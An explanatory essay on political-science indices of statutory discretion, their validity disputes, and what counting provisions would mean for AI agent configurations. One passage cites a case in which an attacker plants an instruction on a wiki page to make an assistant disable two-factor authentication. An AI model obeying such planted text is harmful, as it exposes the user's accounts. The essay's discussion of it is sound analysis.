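# Indices of statutory discretion: disputes over their validity, and what the disputes mean for measuring AI agents

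## How a discretion index turns a statute into a number

A discretion index is a number that expresses how much freedom a law leaves to the government body that carries it out. Political scientists compute it by reading the law, or a summary of it, and counting how many provisions give authority to the executive and how many kinds of limits the law places on that authority. The best-known index is the one in Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999), a study of 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. Some scholars have since adapted it to other legal systems. Others have criticized it for reasons ranging from its arithmetic to the quality of the texts its coders read.

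In this literature, discretion is the range of choices left to someone who acts on delegated authority, after subtracting the limits on that authority. The principal is whoever delegates, here a legislature, and the agency is the government body that carries out the statute. AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions with tools on someone's behalf, also work under written grants of authority: the instructions, permissions and settings that a company or a user puts in place before the system starts work. Someone could count those too, but the count's usefulness would depend a good deal on how well the method works on statutes, where scholars have had more than twenty-five years to find fault with it.

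### Why legislatures delegate, and why they attach strings

A legislature could in principle write every detail of policy into its laws, and occasionally it nearly does. In 1973 the US Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent, which left the executive branch to decide only when to send the cheques. More often the details are too many or too technical, or will need changing before Congress returns to them.

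Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress's choice about delegation to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. Congress can work out the details of policy in its own committees, which takes time and involves trading favours among members, or it can leave them to an agency that knows more about the subject but may want something different. On this account, members delegate up to the point where the political drawbacks of losing control match the drawbacks of doing the work themselves. Airline safety favours delegation because it demands expertise, members and regulators want much the same thing, and politicians get no credit when planes land safely. Tax favours keeping control because members like to grant tax breaks to particular industries themselves. Of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969,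 three delegated substantive authority to the executive.

Delegation creates a problem that political scientists call bureaucratic drift. Suppose the favourite policies of the House, the Senate and the President are the corners of a triangle, and the three compromise on a law somewhere inside it. The agency that carries out the law prefers a policy outside the triangle, so it moves policy to the point of the triangle nearest to its preference. The result differs from the compromise, but the three cannot undo it by legislation, because a new law needs all of them to agree and any move away from the agency's choice makes at least one of them worse off.

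Legislators anticipate this and can write the agency's procedures in advance (whom it must consult, what it must report), then watch it through hearings, budgets and the courts. They can also limit how far the agency may move policy, for instance by allowing it to set farm price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark price. Earlier theorists had equated discretion with how far an agency could go before politicians managed to overturn its decisions. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that Congress will often want a tighter limit and will write it into the statute. Much of the case for measuring discretion from statutes depends on this argument, because if the only limits that mattered were those politicians could impose after the fact, the text would be a poor measure of discretion.

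The opening case in *Delegating Powers* includes most of these elements. By 1988 Congress had gone a dozen years without closing a military base, because no member would agree to lose one and many Democrats did not trust the Defense Department to choose fairly. So Congress set up a twelve-member commission to list bases for closure. No more than half of the commission's staff could be people who had worked for the department, and each closure had to pay for itself within six years. The Secretary of Defense had fifteen days to accept or reject the whole list, and Congress then had forty-five working days to pass a resolution against it, also without amendments. The commission named 86 bases for closure and 54 for realignment, and neither the Secretary nor Congress rejected the list. A Virginia congressman whose district included Fort Monroe wrote the six-year rule. The fort stayed open because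 it still held unexploded Confederate shells, and clearing them would have cost more than the closure would save for at least twenty-five years.

Critics of delegation, including the law professor David Schoenbrod, argued in the 1990s that Congress routinely hands its hard choices to unelected officials and so escapes blame for them. They wanted the courts to revive the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional principle that Congress may not give away its power to legislate. Examples could not settle whether Congress did this routinely, because either side could always find more. Critics could cite the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required industry to use the best available technology and left the Environmental Protection Agency to work out what "best" meant, while their opponents could cite the tax code, which leaves almost nothing open.

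Watching Congress at work does not settle the question either. Members rarely cut an agency's budget or reject a nominee, but an observer cannot tell whether this is because they have stopped paying attention or because agencies fear them too much to defy them. Researchers can read statutes, however, and if they could score each one for the discretion it grants, they could test whether the scores rise and fall as a theory predicts.

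A discretion index must be valid and reliable. It is valid if it measures discretion, and reliable if repeated or independent coding of the same text gives the same result.

### What the coders counted

Epstein and O'Halloran took their laws from a list that the political scientist David Mayhew had compiled to study whether Congress passes fewer important laws when one party holds the presidency and the other the legislature. Mayhew identified important laws from the year-end round-ups in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, then added laws that later historians and observers judged to be of lasting significance. His list had 267 enactments for 1947 to 1990. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of 1991–92, dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and laws for which they lacked an adequate summary, and ended with 257. Because the sample covers landmark legislation,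 the scores may not apply to the routine laws that make up most of the statute book.

The coders worked from summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that reported on Congress and listed the major provisions of each important act, rather than from the statutes themselves. This made the job feasible, but any omissions or errors in the summaries carried over into the index. A "provision" in the index is an item on a journalist's list, not a section or clause of the law. The laws averaged 45 provisions each and ranged from 1 to 674.

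The coders then marked each provision that delegated discretionary authority to the executive branch. They did not count orders to do something fixed, so the Social Security increase of 1973 is listed among the laws with no delegation, even though it required an agency to pay out a great deal of money. The average law had between 11 and 12 delegating provisions. Each delegating provision adds one to the count, however much discretion it grants. A provision that lets a Secretary set price supports within a band counts the same as one that lets him set them at any level.

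Epstein and O'Halloran drew up a separate checklist of fourteen types of constraint, based on research on congressional oversight and the laws in their sample. For each law, the coders recorded whether each type appeared at least once. The table paraphrases the question for each type, in order of how many of the 257 laws contained it.

| Type of constraint | What the coder asks | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
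| Rulemaking requirements | Must the agency make rules or decide cases in a set way, beyond what general administrative law demands? | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | Must it report on its rulemaking? | 55% |
| Time limits | Does the delegated authority expire? | 50% |
| Spending limits | Is there a ceiling on what it may allocate to an activity? | 50% |
| Exemptions | Does some group or product escape the regulation for a time? | 46% |
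| Appointment power limits | Are there limits on appointments beyond Senate consent? | 32% |
| Consultation requirements | Must it consult anyone before it acts? | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | Does the act let an injured party appeal? | 26% |
| Compensations | Does some group get extra time, or a concession for its costs? | 16% |
| Legislative veto | Can Congress, on its own, strike down a regulation afterwards? | 13% |
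| Legislative action required | Does a decision need Congress's approval to take effect? | 12% |
| Public hearings | Does the act require them? | 12% |
| Executive action required | Does a decision need approval from the President or another agency? | 11% |
| Direct oversight | Does the act name an outside body to review the agency, such as an auditor? | 7% |

Applying the checklist to the base-closing law takes judgement. The Secretary's power to reject the list looks like "executive action required". The duty to consult Congress when choosing the commissioners might count as a consultation requirement, although the checklist item covers consultation before the agency's final actions. The resolution of disapproval is harder to code because it resembles a legislative veto, but the President could have vetoed it, so Congress did not hold the power alone. The six-year rule, which actually saved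 a base, fits no obvious category on the checklist. A coder might put it under rulemaking requirements or leave it out.

### The formula

Two ratios come out of the counting. The delegation ratio, *r*, is the number of provisions that delegate to the executive divided by the number of all provisions. The constraint ratio, *f*, is the number of constraint types present at least once divided by the fourteen on the checklist. Each runs from 0 to 1. The discretion index, *d*, is what remains of the first after the second has taken its share:

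*d* = *r* − *r*·*f* = *r*(1 − *f*)

Epstein and O'Halloran subtract *r*·*f* from *r*, rather than subtracting *f* directly, because constraints can remove only authority that the law has delegated. They compare delegated authority to water in a cup, and constraints to pouring some of it out. The same long list of procedures therefore removes less discretion from a law that delegates little than from one that delegates a lot. In this comparison, *f* is the fraction of the water poured out, and *r*·*f* is the amount.

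Epstein and O'Halloran point out that the multiplication also rules out negative discretion and puts delegation and constraint into common units, so that subtracting one from the other makes sense. Many other formulas would do the same, so the main argument for multiplying is the cup analogy. It rests on an easily missed assumption that each type of constraint removes the same share, one fourteenth, of whatever authority the law grants, whether the constraint is a yearly report or the need for Congress to approve every decision. The book defends the equal weights with a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for common dimensions behind many variables.

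The Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which put the results of a round of international trade talks into American law, serves as the worked example in *Delegating Powers*. Its summary lists 59 provisions, of which 24 delegate authority to the executive, so *r* = 24/59, or 0.41. Seven of the fourteen constraint types appear, so *f* = 7/14 = 0.5. The constraints take away half of what the law delegates:

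*d* = 0.41 − (0.41 × 0.5) = 0.205

Plain subtraction would have given 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09, and it is unclear what negative discretion would mean.

In the example, adding one more delegating provision to the act raises *d* by about 0.005, while adding one more type of constraint lowers it by about 0.029, nearly six times as much. Each type of constraint weighs more because there are only fourteen types, compared with 59 provisions. Adding a second reporting requirement leaves the constraint ratio unchanged, because the checklist records only whether each type of constraint is present. But if the summary lists the new requirement as a separate provision, the total rises from 59 to 60, so *r* falls slightly and *d* falls with it, to 0.20. A coder who merged two provisions in the summary, or split one, would shift the score by about as much as a real change in the law.

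The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990, a deficit-reduction package, is an extreme case. Its delegation ratio was 0.16, which is low though not remarkable. But it carried 12 of the 14 constraint types, the most of any law in the sample, and so

*d* = 0.16 × (1 − 12/14) = 0.023

The constraints remove six-sevenths of a delegation score that was already low. The formula cannot show whether officials who worked under that act felt they had almost no discretion.

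Across the 257 laws, Epstein and O'Halloran report a mean delegation ratio of 0.28, a mean constraint ratio of 0.31 and a mean discretion index of 0.18. (The 1997 draft of the book has 0.29, 0.31 and 0.19, which is not a substantive difference.) A constraint ratio of 0.31 means that the typical law used four or five of the fourteen types of constraint. Multiplying the means gives 0.284 × (1 − 0.310) = 0.196, but the reported mean index is 0.183 because laws that delegate more also tend to carry more types of constraint. Given the published standard deviations, the correlation between *r* and *f* is about 0.33. Some of that must be mechanical, since a law that delegates nothing has nothing to constrain. The rest is what one would expect if legislators add constraints as they delegate more.

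Twenty-five laws scored zero. Some could hardly have scored otherwise, such as the act that made Martin Luther King's birthday a public holiday, which had one provision. Others were long and detailed, like the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, which had eighty provisions and no delegations. Only nine laws scored above 0.5. Two of these, a 1961 appropriation for an Inter-American aid program and the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, scored 1.00, which requires every provision to delegate and no constraints to appear. Short laws easily score at the extremes, because the delegation ratio of a law with one provision can only be 0 or 1.

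Epstein and O'Halloran take the low average as evidence against the critics of delegation, who should have expected high *r*, low *f* and many laws near the top of the scale. That is a lot to infer from the average. A score of 0.18 does not mean that agencies decided 18 percent of anything, and a shorter checklist, or one with rarer constraints, would have produced a different average from the same laws. Comparisons between laws scored in the same way are more reliable, and Epstein and O'Halloran built the index mainly to make them. For example, average discretion was higher in the 1960s than in the 1980s. When they split the trend into its parts, they found that the delegation ratio had stayed roughly level since the war while constraints had accumulated, which a count of delegations alone would not have shown.

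They also used the scores to test their theory of why Congress delegates. The index was about 0.04 lower, or roughly a fifth of its mean, under divided government, when the party opposing the President controls a chamber. It was higher for laws from committees whose members were unrepresentative of the wider House, and in policy areas where committees held more hearings, their proxy for complexity. The theory predicts all three results. The results also give the index some support, but only to the extent that one already finds the theory believable, because the same regressions test both. A bad measure of discretion could still pick up party conflict if, say, a hostile Congress writes longer and more detailed laws.

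Franchino (1998), in *Institutionalism and Commission's Executive Discretion*, soon applied the method to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, by looking at what European legislation delegates to it. The EU version of the index still reduces a delegation ratio by a constraint ratio, but its checklist has 12 types of constraint. That small change makes scores from the two systems awkward to compare. If 40 percent of a law's provisions delegate authority and the law contains six types of constraint, it scores 0.23 on the American checklist and 0.20 on the European one, even though the executive's powers are the same.

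## Three views of what a measure of discretion should capture

The American and European indices use different checklists, but their makers share a picture of what they are trying to measure. Epstein and O'Halloran draw it as a pyramid of decisions. The basic choices in a law, such as who will receive Social Security and on what basis, are at the top, and details such as how and when to post the cheques are at the bottom. Congress settles the decisions above a certain line in the text of the law and leaves the rest to the executive. An agency's discretion is the part below the line.

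Nobody can draw this pyramid for a real statute, because nobody has a list of every decision involved in carrying out the statute. Scholars therefore need a substitute they can observe. Some count the provisions that hand over authority and the limits on that authority. Others measure how much text the legislators wrote. A third group doubts that the text shows who decides, and studies what happens after the law has passed.

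### Counting grants and limits

The case for counting statutory provisions starts from the claim that the legislature decides how far to limit an agency's discretion and that the limits it writes will bind the agency. Epstein and O'Halloran's example is benzene, an industrial chemical. If Congress had put a limit of one part per million into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor would have had little choice but to enforce it. The courts would have stopped a Secretary who tried a different figure, even if the House, the Senate and the President could not agree on a response. So the limit binds even when politicians are too divided to punish an agency for ignoring it, and a scholar can find it by reading the law.

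Counting only grants of authority would mislead, because it would treat the Line Item Veto Act of 1996 like a mandate with almost no guidance. The act allowed the President to cancel individual spending items and certain tax breaks, and its opponents attacked it as a surrender of legislative power. (The Supreme Court struck it down, though not under the nondelegation doctrine.) Epstein and O'Halloran reply that Congress had defined the power clearly and aimed it at one problem, the local spending projects that members trade for one another's votes.

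Most of the limits on the American checklist are procedures, such as hearings, that don't dictate an agency's decision. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that they still reduce its freedom, drawing on a distinction that the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz made between police patrols and fire alarms. Legislators can patrol by gathering their own information about what an agency is doing, but this takes time and staff. Or they can wait for an alarm from the groups that the agency's decisions affect, which already know the subject and will complain to their representatives when the agency does something they dislike. A duty to consult these groups warns them of what is coming, and a right of appeal lets them fight it, so the agency has less room to depart from what Congress wanted.

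A fixed checklist also lets scholars compare very different laws, since the same fourteen questions apply to a farm law from 1950 and a clean-air law from 1990. In Epstein and O'Halloran's sample, health and environmental laws are prominent among the highest scores, while tax, minimum-wage and Social Security laws make up much of the group at zero. Their theory is about why Congress delegates more on some subjects than on others, so a measure that worked only within one subject could not test it. According to *Coding Rules for Discretion*, an appendix to *Delegating Powers*, two researchers coded each data set independently, a third checked the result, and Epstein and O'Halloran then checked every law themselves.

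Counting can also show how a law divides discretion between two bodies. *Where does implementation lie?* (Migliorati 2020) follows Franchino's approach to code 309 EU laws. The European Commission carries out some of these laws, member states carry out others, and many involve both. A provision that lets the Commission adopt decisions or set standards counts as a grant to the Commission, while one under which member states "may" take some action counts as a grant to national administrations. Migliorati then weights the grants by the constraints on each side. National discretion comes out about twice as high as the Commission's. The Commission scores zero in 107 of the laws and national administrations in 30. Subtracting one score from the other gives the balance between the two for each law. A word count could not give this balance, because both bodies work under the same text.

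### Measuring how much legislators write

Huber and Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), a comparative study of how legislatures write laws, gives the main argument for measuring discretion by the length of a statute. In a chapter called *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking*, they compare a statute to the plans for a building: the more detailed the plans, the less the builder decides on site. Legislators can add detail by requiring or forbidding actions, and by settling the policy itself or the procedure for making it. Each added instruction takes more words and removes a choice the agency would otherwise have had, so a longer law should leave less discretion.

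Scholars who count provisions accept much of this. Epstein and O'Halloran quote the political scientist Terry Moe, who wrote that the most direct way to control an agency is to specify "in excruciating detail" what it must do and how. Moe thought such detail produced clumsy organizations, but he did not doubt that it controlled them.

There is also reason to think that policy language limits an agency more than procedure does. An agency that must hold hearings on benzene can still choose among many limits afterward, while an agency whose statute sets the limit at one part per million has no such choice. Epstein and O'Halloran concede something similar when they write that procedures can ease the problem of overseeing better-informed officials but never solve it. Yet their index would count a fixed benzene limit only as one more provision that grants no authority, which would barely change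 the score of a long law. Anyone who thinks policy detail is the main limit on agencies will want a measure that counts every line of it.

Length is also easier to use as a measure outside the United States, because all legislatures write laws in words. The American checklist asks about Senate consent and about duties beyond those in the US Administrative Procedure Act, so scholars elsewhere have to rewrite it. Huber and Shipan wanted to compare presidential systems with parliamentary ones, and they knew of no earlier study that had looked systematically at how statutes differ within either group. One of their comparisons is between Ireland's sexual harassment law, which is precise and explicit, and Germany's, which is much more ambiguous.

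The Irish and German laws can be fairly compared because they deal with the same problem. Some subjects involve more decisions than others, and a law that settles half the decisions on a large subject will usually be longer than one that settles every decision on a small subject. The one-line Martin Luther King holiday act left the executive nothing to decide, while a hundred-page health-insurance law could leave it a great deal.

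Huber and Shipan therefore compare laws on the same subject. Their American cases concern Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that the states help to run. As they explain in *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, a later chapter of the book, sudden changes in Medicaid policymaking in the mid-1990s let them study how a large number of states legislated on the same basic issue. When the subject is the same, the pyramid of decisions is roughly the same size in every state, so a longer law suggests that the legislature settled more of it.

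Shipan has kept to this restriction. In *Where Is Presidential Power?*, Lowande and Shipan (2021) call word counts valuable for comparisons within a policy area but potentially problematic across areas. They add that the method has to leave out omnibus laws, which cover several areas. So a scholar who measures length gives up comparisons between areas such as tax and health, which Epstein and O'Halloran's checklist allows.

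Many researchers have accepted this trade-off. According to Lauterbach's working paper *Measuring Effective Lawmaking* (2021), length is the most common stand-in for a law's content in research on delegation. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* uses a more recent variant, in which software measures how detailed US state laws are. State laws became more detailed after reforms that made agencies more independent, as one would expect if legislators write more specific instructions for agencies they control less. The article measures delegation to governors separately, so it does not use detail to measure how much authority a law hands over.

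### Studying who decides

Both of these approaches look for discretion in the law's text. The economists Aghion and Tirole gave a reason to question this in 1997, when they distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between real and formal authority to companies that use AI systems to support management decisions. Suppose a system draws up a manager's options and describes the trade-offs, while the manager keeps the right to sign off. If she sees only the options on the list and lacks the time or knowledge to look for others, the system has gained real authority and she retains only formal authority.

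The same can happen between Congress and an agency. A law that requires congressional approval for an agency's decisions gets a lower discretion score, but the requirement doesn't reduce the agency's discretion in practice if only the agency understands the subject and Congress approves whatever the agency sends. A score can also overstate discretion. An agency with broad authority has little discretion in practice if it has no staff to use that authority, or if its officials expect Congress to cut their budget for trying.

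Laws also outlast the people who wrote them. In *Working with Statutes*, Bernstein and Rodríguez (2025) interviewed dozens of agency officials and describe agencies as custodians who manage statutes that outlive any governing coalition. Lowande and Shipan point out that presidents can find authority in old laws that never specifically directed them to act. A scholar who reads only the original text would miss how later officials have interpreted and used it.

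On this view, measuring discretion means finding out who actually decides. An investigator can take a single law and, using the index's categories as a guide, ask the people who work with it whether each written limit ever constrained anyone. This work is slow and covers few laws. Lowande and Shipan instead surveyed scholars of the presidency, reasoning that experts take into account court rulings, unspent money and the Constitution as well as the statutes.

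Researchers could also count what the executive does, but this is difficult. The US President signs at least two dozen kinds of document, and Lowande and Shipan note that some major initiatives trace back to no formal directive. One is Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which gave hundreds of thousands of immigrants temporary legal status. Inaction is even harder to interpret. Lowande and Shipan define discretion as the authority to decide whether to act and, if so, how. An agency that has done nothing may have lacked this authority, or may have had it and chosen not to act.

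### Intent, latitude and conduct

The scholars disagree partly because they are measuring different things and calling them all discretion. The term can mean legislative intent (what legislators meant to leave open), legal latitude (what an agency may lawfully do) or conduct (what the agency does in practice). A measure can be valid for one of these and not for another.

Epstein and O'Halloran, like Huber and Shipan, mainly want to explain legislators' choices. The lower scores that Epstein and O'Halloran find under divided government represent choices that Congress made. In *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, Huber and Shipan likewise assume that politicians are motivated by policy and design statutes accordingly. The text is good evidence of these choices because the legislators wrote it. A reporting requirement shows that Congress wanted to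 monitor an agency, even if nobody ever reads the reports. The evidence is weaker where legislators leave the drafting to lawyers who follow a national house style, since a long law may then reflect the lawyers' habits rather than the legislators' choices.

Legal latitude depends on much more than one statute. Under a doctrine called *Chevron*, American judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Bernstein and Rodríguez wrote their article after the Supreme Court overruled it. The ruling weakened agencies' authority to interpret every ambiguous statute they administer without changing the statutes' text, so neither a discretion index nor a word count would detect the difference. Latitude also depends on budgets. Bolton and Thrower measure discretion from spending laws by comparing the new money an agency may spend with the number of pages of restrictions on it.

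Comparisons between countries make the problem larger. *Administrative Law and Bureaucratic Autonomy in a Comparative European Perspective* (2025) relates officials' autonomy to judicial review and personal liability, among other things, across four administrative traditions. *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a literature survey, reports that some democracies impose fewer procedures beforehand and rely on stronger review afterwards. Two countries could pass equally short laws on the same subject but leave their officials with very different latitude if courts in one country scrutinize officials' actions much more closely.

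Whether a legislative veto, one item on Epstein and O'Halloran's checklist, should be coded as a constraint depends on which of the three meanings of discretion is being measured. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not strike down a regulation without passing a new law, but Congress kept writing such vetoes into statutes. A veto clause written since then is evidence of what legislators intended, but it does not reduce the agency's legal latitude. It may still affect the agency's conduct, because an agency that depends on Congress for its budget has reason to respect the clause.

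It also matters whose discretion is being measured. A clause that makes an agency get the President's approval lowers a law's score, but it adds to the President's power. Lowande and Shipan criticize existing measures for mixing the two up. The American index counts exemptions as constraints because they put some group beyond an agency's reach, while Migliorati's coding counts an exemption for member states as a grant of authority to them, since they carry out the law.

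### Where the views part

Those who measure discretion by reading statutes disagree most sharply over how constraints combine. Epstein and O'Halloran's formula weights all types of constraint equally and ignores repeats. A word count weights each constraint by its length, so a long reporting clause counts for more than a one-line requirement that Congress approve each decision. Someone who studies what agencies do in practice would expect the approval requirement to matter a great deal in some agencies and hardly at all in others.

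They also differ on what length means. Take a law with 40 provisions, 10 of which delegate, and 7 of the 14 types of constraint. Its discretion index is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Congress then adds 20 provisions of average length, making the law 50% longer. If all 20 are fixed instructions, the delegation ratio falls to 10/60 and the index to 0.083. If all 20 grant new powers and add no new type of constraint, the ratio rises to 30/60 and the index doubles to 0.25. A word count would show the same loss of discretion in both cases. Huber and Shipan's measure therefore depends on legislators rarely using extra words to grant new powers, at least among laws on the same subject.

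Scholars also disagree about whether the coding can be trusted. Epstein and O'Halloran rely on people to decide what counts as a grant of authority, and Lowande and Shipan object that others will find such hand coding difficult to replicate. Counting words takes almost no judgement, which is a large part of its appeal, but scholars still need judgement to interpret the count. Interviews and expert surveys depend on judgement throughout.

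Whether the text predicts what agencies do matters more to some of these scholars than to others. Those who study why legislators delegate can leave the question open, because they use the text only as a record of legislators' choices. But Epstein and O'Halloran also cite their low average score to answer critics who fear that Congress has lost control of the agencies, and that argument holds only if the written limits affect what officials do.

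## What the index would count in an AI agent's configuration

Congress passes a statute as a single text, so everyone who scores it can read the same words. An AI agent works under several texts and settings at once, written by different people, and a coder would have to gather all of them before counting anything.

### The parts of a configuration

The table lists what would take the place of the statute. The operator is the business or person that deploys the AI agent, and the user is whoever gives it work. Sometimes they are the same person.

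| Part | What it is | Who can read it | What gives it effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The company that trains the model sets out how it should behave for every customer | Anyone | The model's compliance |
| Standing instructions | The operator describes the AI agent's job and its limits | Usually the operator alone | The model's compliance |
| Request | The user asks for a particular piece of work | The user, and usually the operator | The model's compliance |
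| Tool permissions | The operator or user selects the programs, accounts and files that the AI agent can reach | Whoever runs the system | Software |
| Approval settings | The operator or user selects when the AI agent must wait for a person's consent | Whoever runs the system | Software |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the published rulebook for the company's models. Operators and users cannot override its highest rules, which are mostly prohibitions, but much of the rest consists of defaults they can change. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lets operators expand or restrict the model's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users may adjust it further within the limits operators set.

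Both companies warn that users may not see the operator's instructions. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives Claude, while other laboratories keep theirs private. An outsider could therefore score the published rules but rarely the unpublished ones. Insiders may also struggle to find all the rules. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a team without a central record has to reconstruct what its AI may do from tool settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever set them up.

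Software limits can have gaps too. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes the approval setting in AutoGen, an open-source framework for building AI agents, which can be "never", "terminate" or "always". Under "always", the AI agent asks for human input after every step, but it can still continue after a delay if the programmer has given it an automatic reply. Someone coding the configuration for the index who saw only the word "always" would record a stricter limit than the one in place.

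Training also shapes what a model will do, but it contains no provisions for the index to count. Anthropic uses its constitution in training and generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, so the model's disposition partly governs what it does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models do not yet fully match the Spec. For example, training can lag behind a revision, or a model can generalise from its training in unintended ways. The index would give two AI agents with identical configurations but different models the same score, however differently they complied. The statutory index similarly misses an agency's professional culture.

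The coder also has to work out which provisions are in force. OpenAI wants its models to collect every instruction that might apply, then discard those that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, those that a later message at the same level replaces, and those that look like mistakes. A user's second message can cancel part of the first, so the number of provisions in force may change several times during a conversation.

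### An invented purchasing agent

Suppose a company deploys an AI agent to buy its supplies. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. The configuration has 20 provisions. Eight grant authority: the AI agent may choose among approved suppliers, negotiate prices, accept substitutes, set delivery dates and so on. Seven are fixed instructions, such as which billing address to use. The other five are limits:

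- a spending cap
- a date on which the authority expires
- a manager's approval for unusual orders
- a log of every purchase
- a duty to consult the department that wants the goods

Each limit matches a different type on Epstein and O'Halloran's checklist, with a little stretching. The log stands in for a reporting requirement. The manager's approval corresponds to "legislative action required", because the manager speaks for the principal. The score is then:

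*r* = 8/20 = 0.40

*f* = 5/14 = 0.36

*d* = 0.40 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.26

Now someone at the company tidies the configuration. She leaves the eight grants alone and rewrites the other twelve provisions as 24 shorter ones. A line that required the billing address and the cost centre on every order becomes two lines, and so does a cap of $500 per order and $5,000 per month. The total rises to 32:

*r* = 8/32 = 0.25

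*d* = 0.25 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.16

The AI agent is allowed to do exactly what it was before, but its score has fallen by more than a third. Adding a real limit of a new type to the original configuration would have lowered *d* by only 0.04, to 0.22, and adding two would have lowered it to 0.18, so the new layout cut the score by more than two extra limits would have. If she had instead split the eight grants into sixteen and changed nothing else, *r* would have risen to 16/28, or 0.57, and *d* to 0.37. The constraint ratio stays at 5/14 in both rearrangements.

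Which parts of the configuration the coder includes matters even more. If the model's published rules added 200 provisions that grant nothing, *r* would drop to 8/220, or 0.04. Every AI agent built on that model would have the same 200 provisions, so it makes sense to leave them out when comparing operators. A comparison between models would need to include them, and would then depend on how each company writes its rules.

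### Why the problem was smaller for statutes

Statutes have the same weakness, as the Trade Agreements Act showed. But legislatures' professional drafters divide laws into sections by convention, and Epstein and O'Halloran's coders worked from summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, whose reporters wrote for much the same readers throughout the period. The reporters had reason to list a spending ceiling once, even if the act used four clauses for it, and no reason to list clerical details.

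This protection was only partial, since the summaries surely varied in their level of detail. Some of that variation averages out over 257 laws, but not when measuring how much discretion a single AI agent has.

Operators share no drafting convention. They may write prose, a bulleted list or a settings file, and nobody summarises all three in a common form. Lawfare quotes an instruction that Claude Opus 4.5 should always comply when people ask for minimal formatting, or for no bullet points, headers, lists or bold type. A coder could count that as one provision or five. The instruction also has nothing to do with authority, yet adding twelve such lines would lower the purchasing example's *r* from 0.40 to 0.25, as the rewriting did.

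Published principles are not much easier to divide up. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares legislation with the principles that developers use in training. It discusses a project in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for an AI model. It argues that many such principles are so vague that it would be hard for them to meet the standards of legal drafting, and that they have no legislative history to help a reader interpret them. One principle is to choose the response that is "most acceptable". It is hard to say whether that grants authority, limits it or does neither.

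A single line can also bring in a whole document. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on a company wiki page. The request contains one provision, but it adopts everything on the page, including whatever someone adds next week. (In the example, an attacker has added an instruction to disable two-factor authentication, and the assistant is supposed to check with the user before obeying it.)

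An operator whose customers wanted a low discretion score could get one by adding a few line breaks to the agent's configuration. Nobody in Congress in 1970 drafted a law to get a low score, because the index did not exist yet.

### Silence and broad tools

Even if everyone wrote configurations in the same style, the delegation ratio would still rest on the assumption that authority comes from provisions. This is a fair approximation for a government agency, which has to trace its powers to some statute, even if its officials later find more authority in the text than Congress expected. But much of an AI agent's authority comes from things that nobody wrote down.

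*Governing AI Agents* (2025), which approaches the subject through the common law of agency, uses the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction doesn't mention advertising, borrowing or hiring, so the AI agent has to interpret how far its authority extends, as a human agent would. Read as a grant, the request is one provision with no constraints, so *d* = 1.00, the same score as the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969. That score is arguably right, but only by accident, because *d* would fall to 0.25 if the user added three lines about the shop's name and colours.

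Where developers' rules are silent, an AI agent has room to act on some subjects and none on others, and a count of provisions would not show the difference. After its highest rules, OpenAI delegates "all remaining power" to system messages, operators and users in a single sentence. This gives authority to those who instruct the AI agent rather than to the AI agent itself, and they can pass it on without listing it. But OpenAI prohibits the AI agent from hacking, deceiving, acquiring resources or creating further AI agents unless an applicable instruction authorises it.

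The same thing happens in software. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* points out that a system may do anything it technically can unless a control stops it, whether or not anyone granted it the authority. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* describes how this can happen in a company when someone changes a default or a permission before the company has updated its rules, and an AI system that only recommended actions starts carrying them out.

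The index understates broad tools even when the grant is explicit. When Cihon and colleagues rated the actions open to AI agents, they put code execution at the top of the scale because it permits any action that software can perform. Eight of the ten applications they examined had it. If the invented company adds one line that lets its AI agent run code, the grants rise to 9 out of 21 and *d* rises only from 0.26 to 0.28, though the agent can now write programs that do nearly anything its accounts and network connection allow. Permission to choose folder colours would have raised the score by the same amount. The statutory index has the same flaw, but few statutes contain a clause this broad.

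### Counting actions instead of provisions

The obvious alternative is to count the actions open to the AI agent rather than the sentences about them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a definition that would suit this purpose. It describes a "delegation envelope", the set *D* of actions that an AI agent may take on its own:

*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)}

*A* is the set of all available actions, and the four Greek letters are tests of meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional permission. An action belongs to *D* only if it passes all four. The AI agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or holds back outside it. Because the agent often cannot be certain that an action passes, the paper adds a second version that requires only a sufficient probability of passing. This threshold can rise with the severity of the action,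 so that signing a ten-year lease needs more certainty than ordering paper.

A delegation ratio could then be the share of *A* that lies inside *D*. Rewriting 12 lines as 24 would not change the ratio, because every action inside *D* would stay inside it and every action outside would stay outside.

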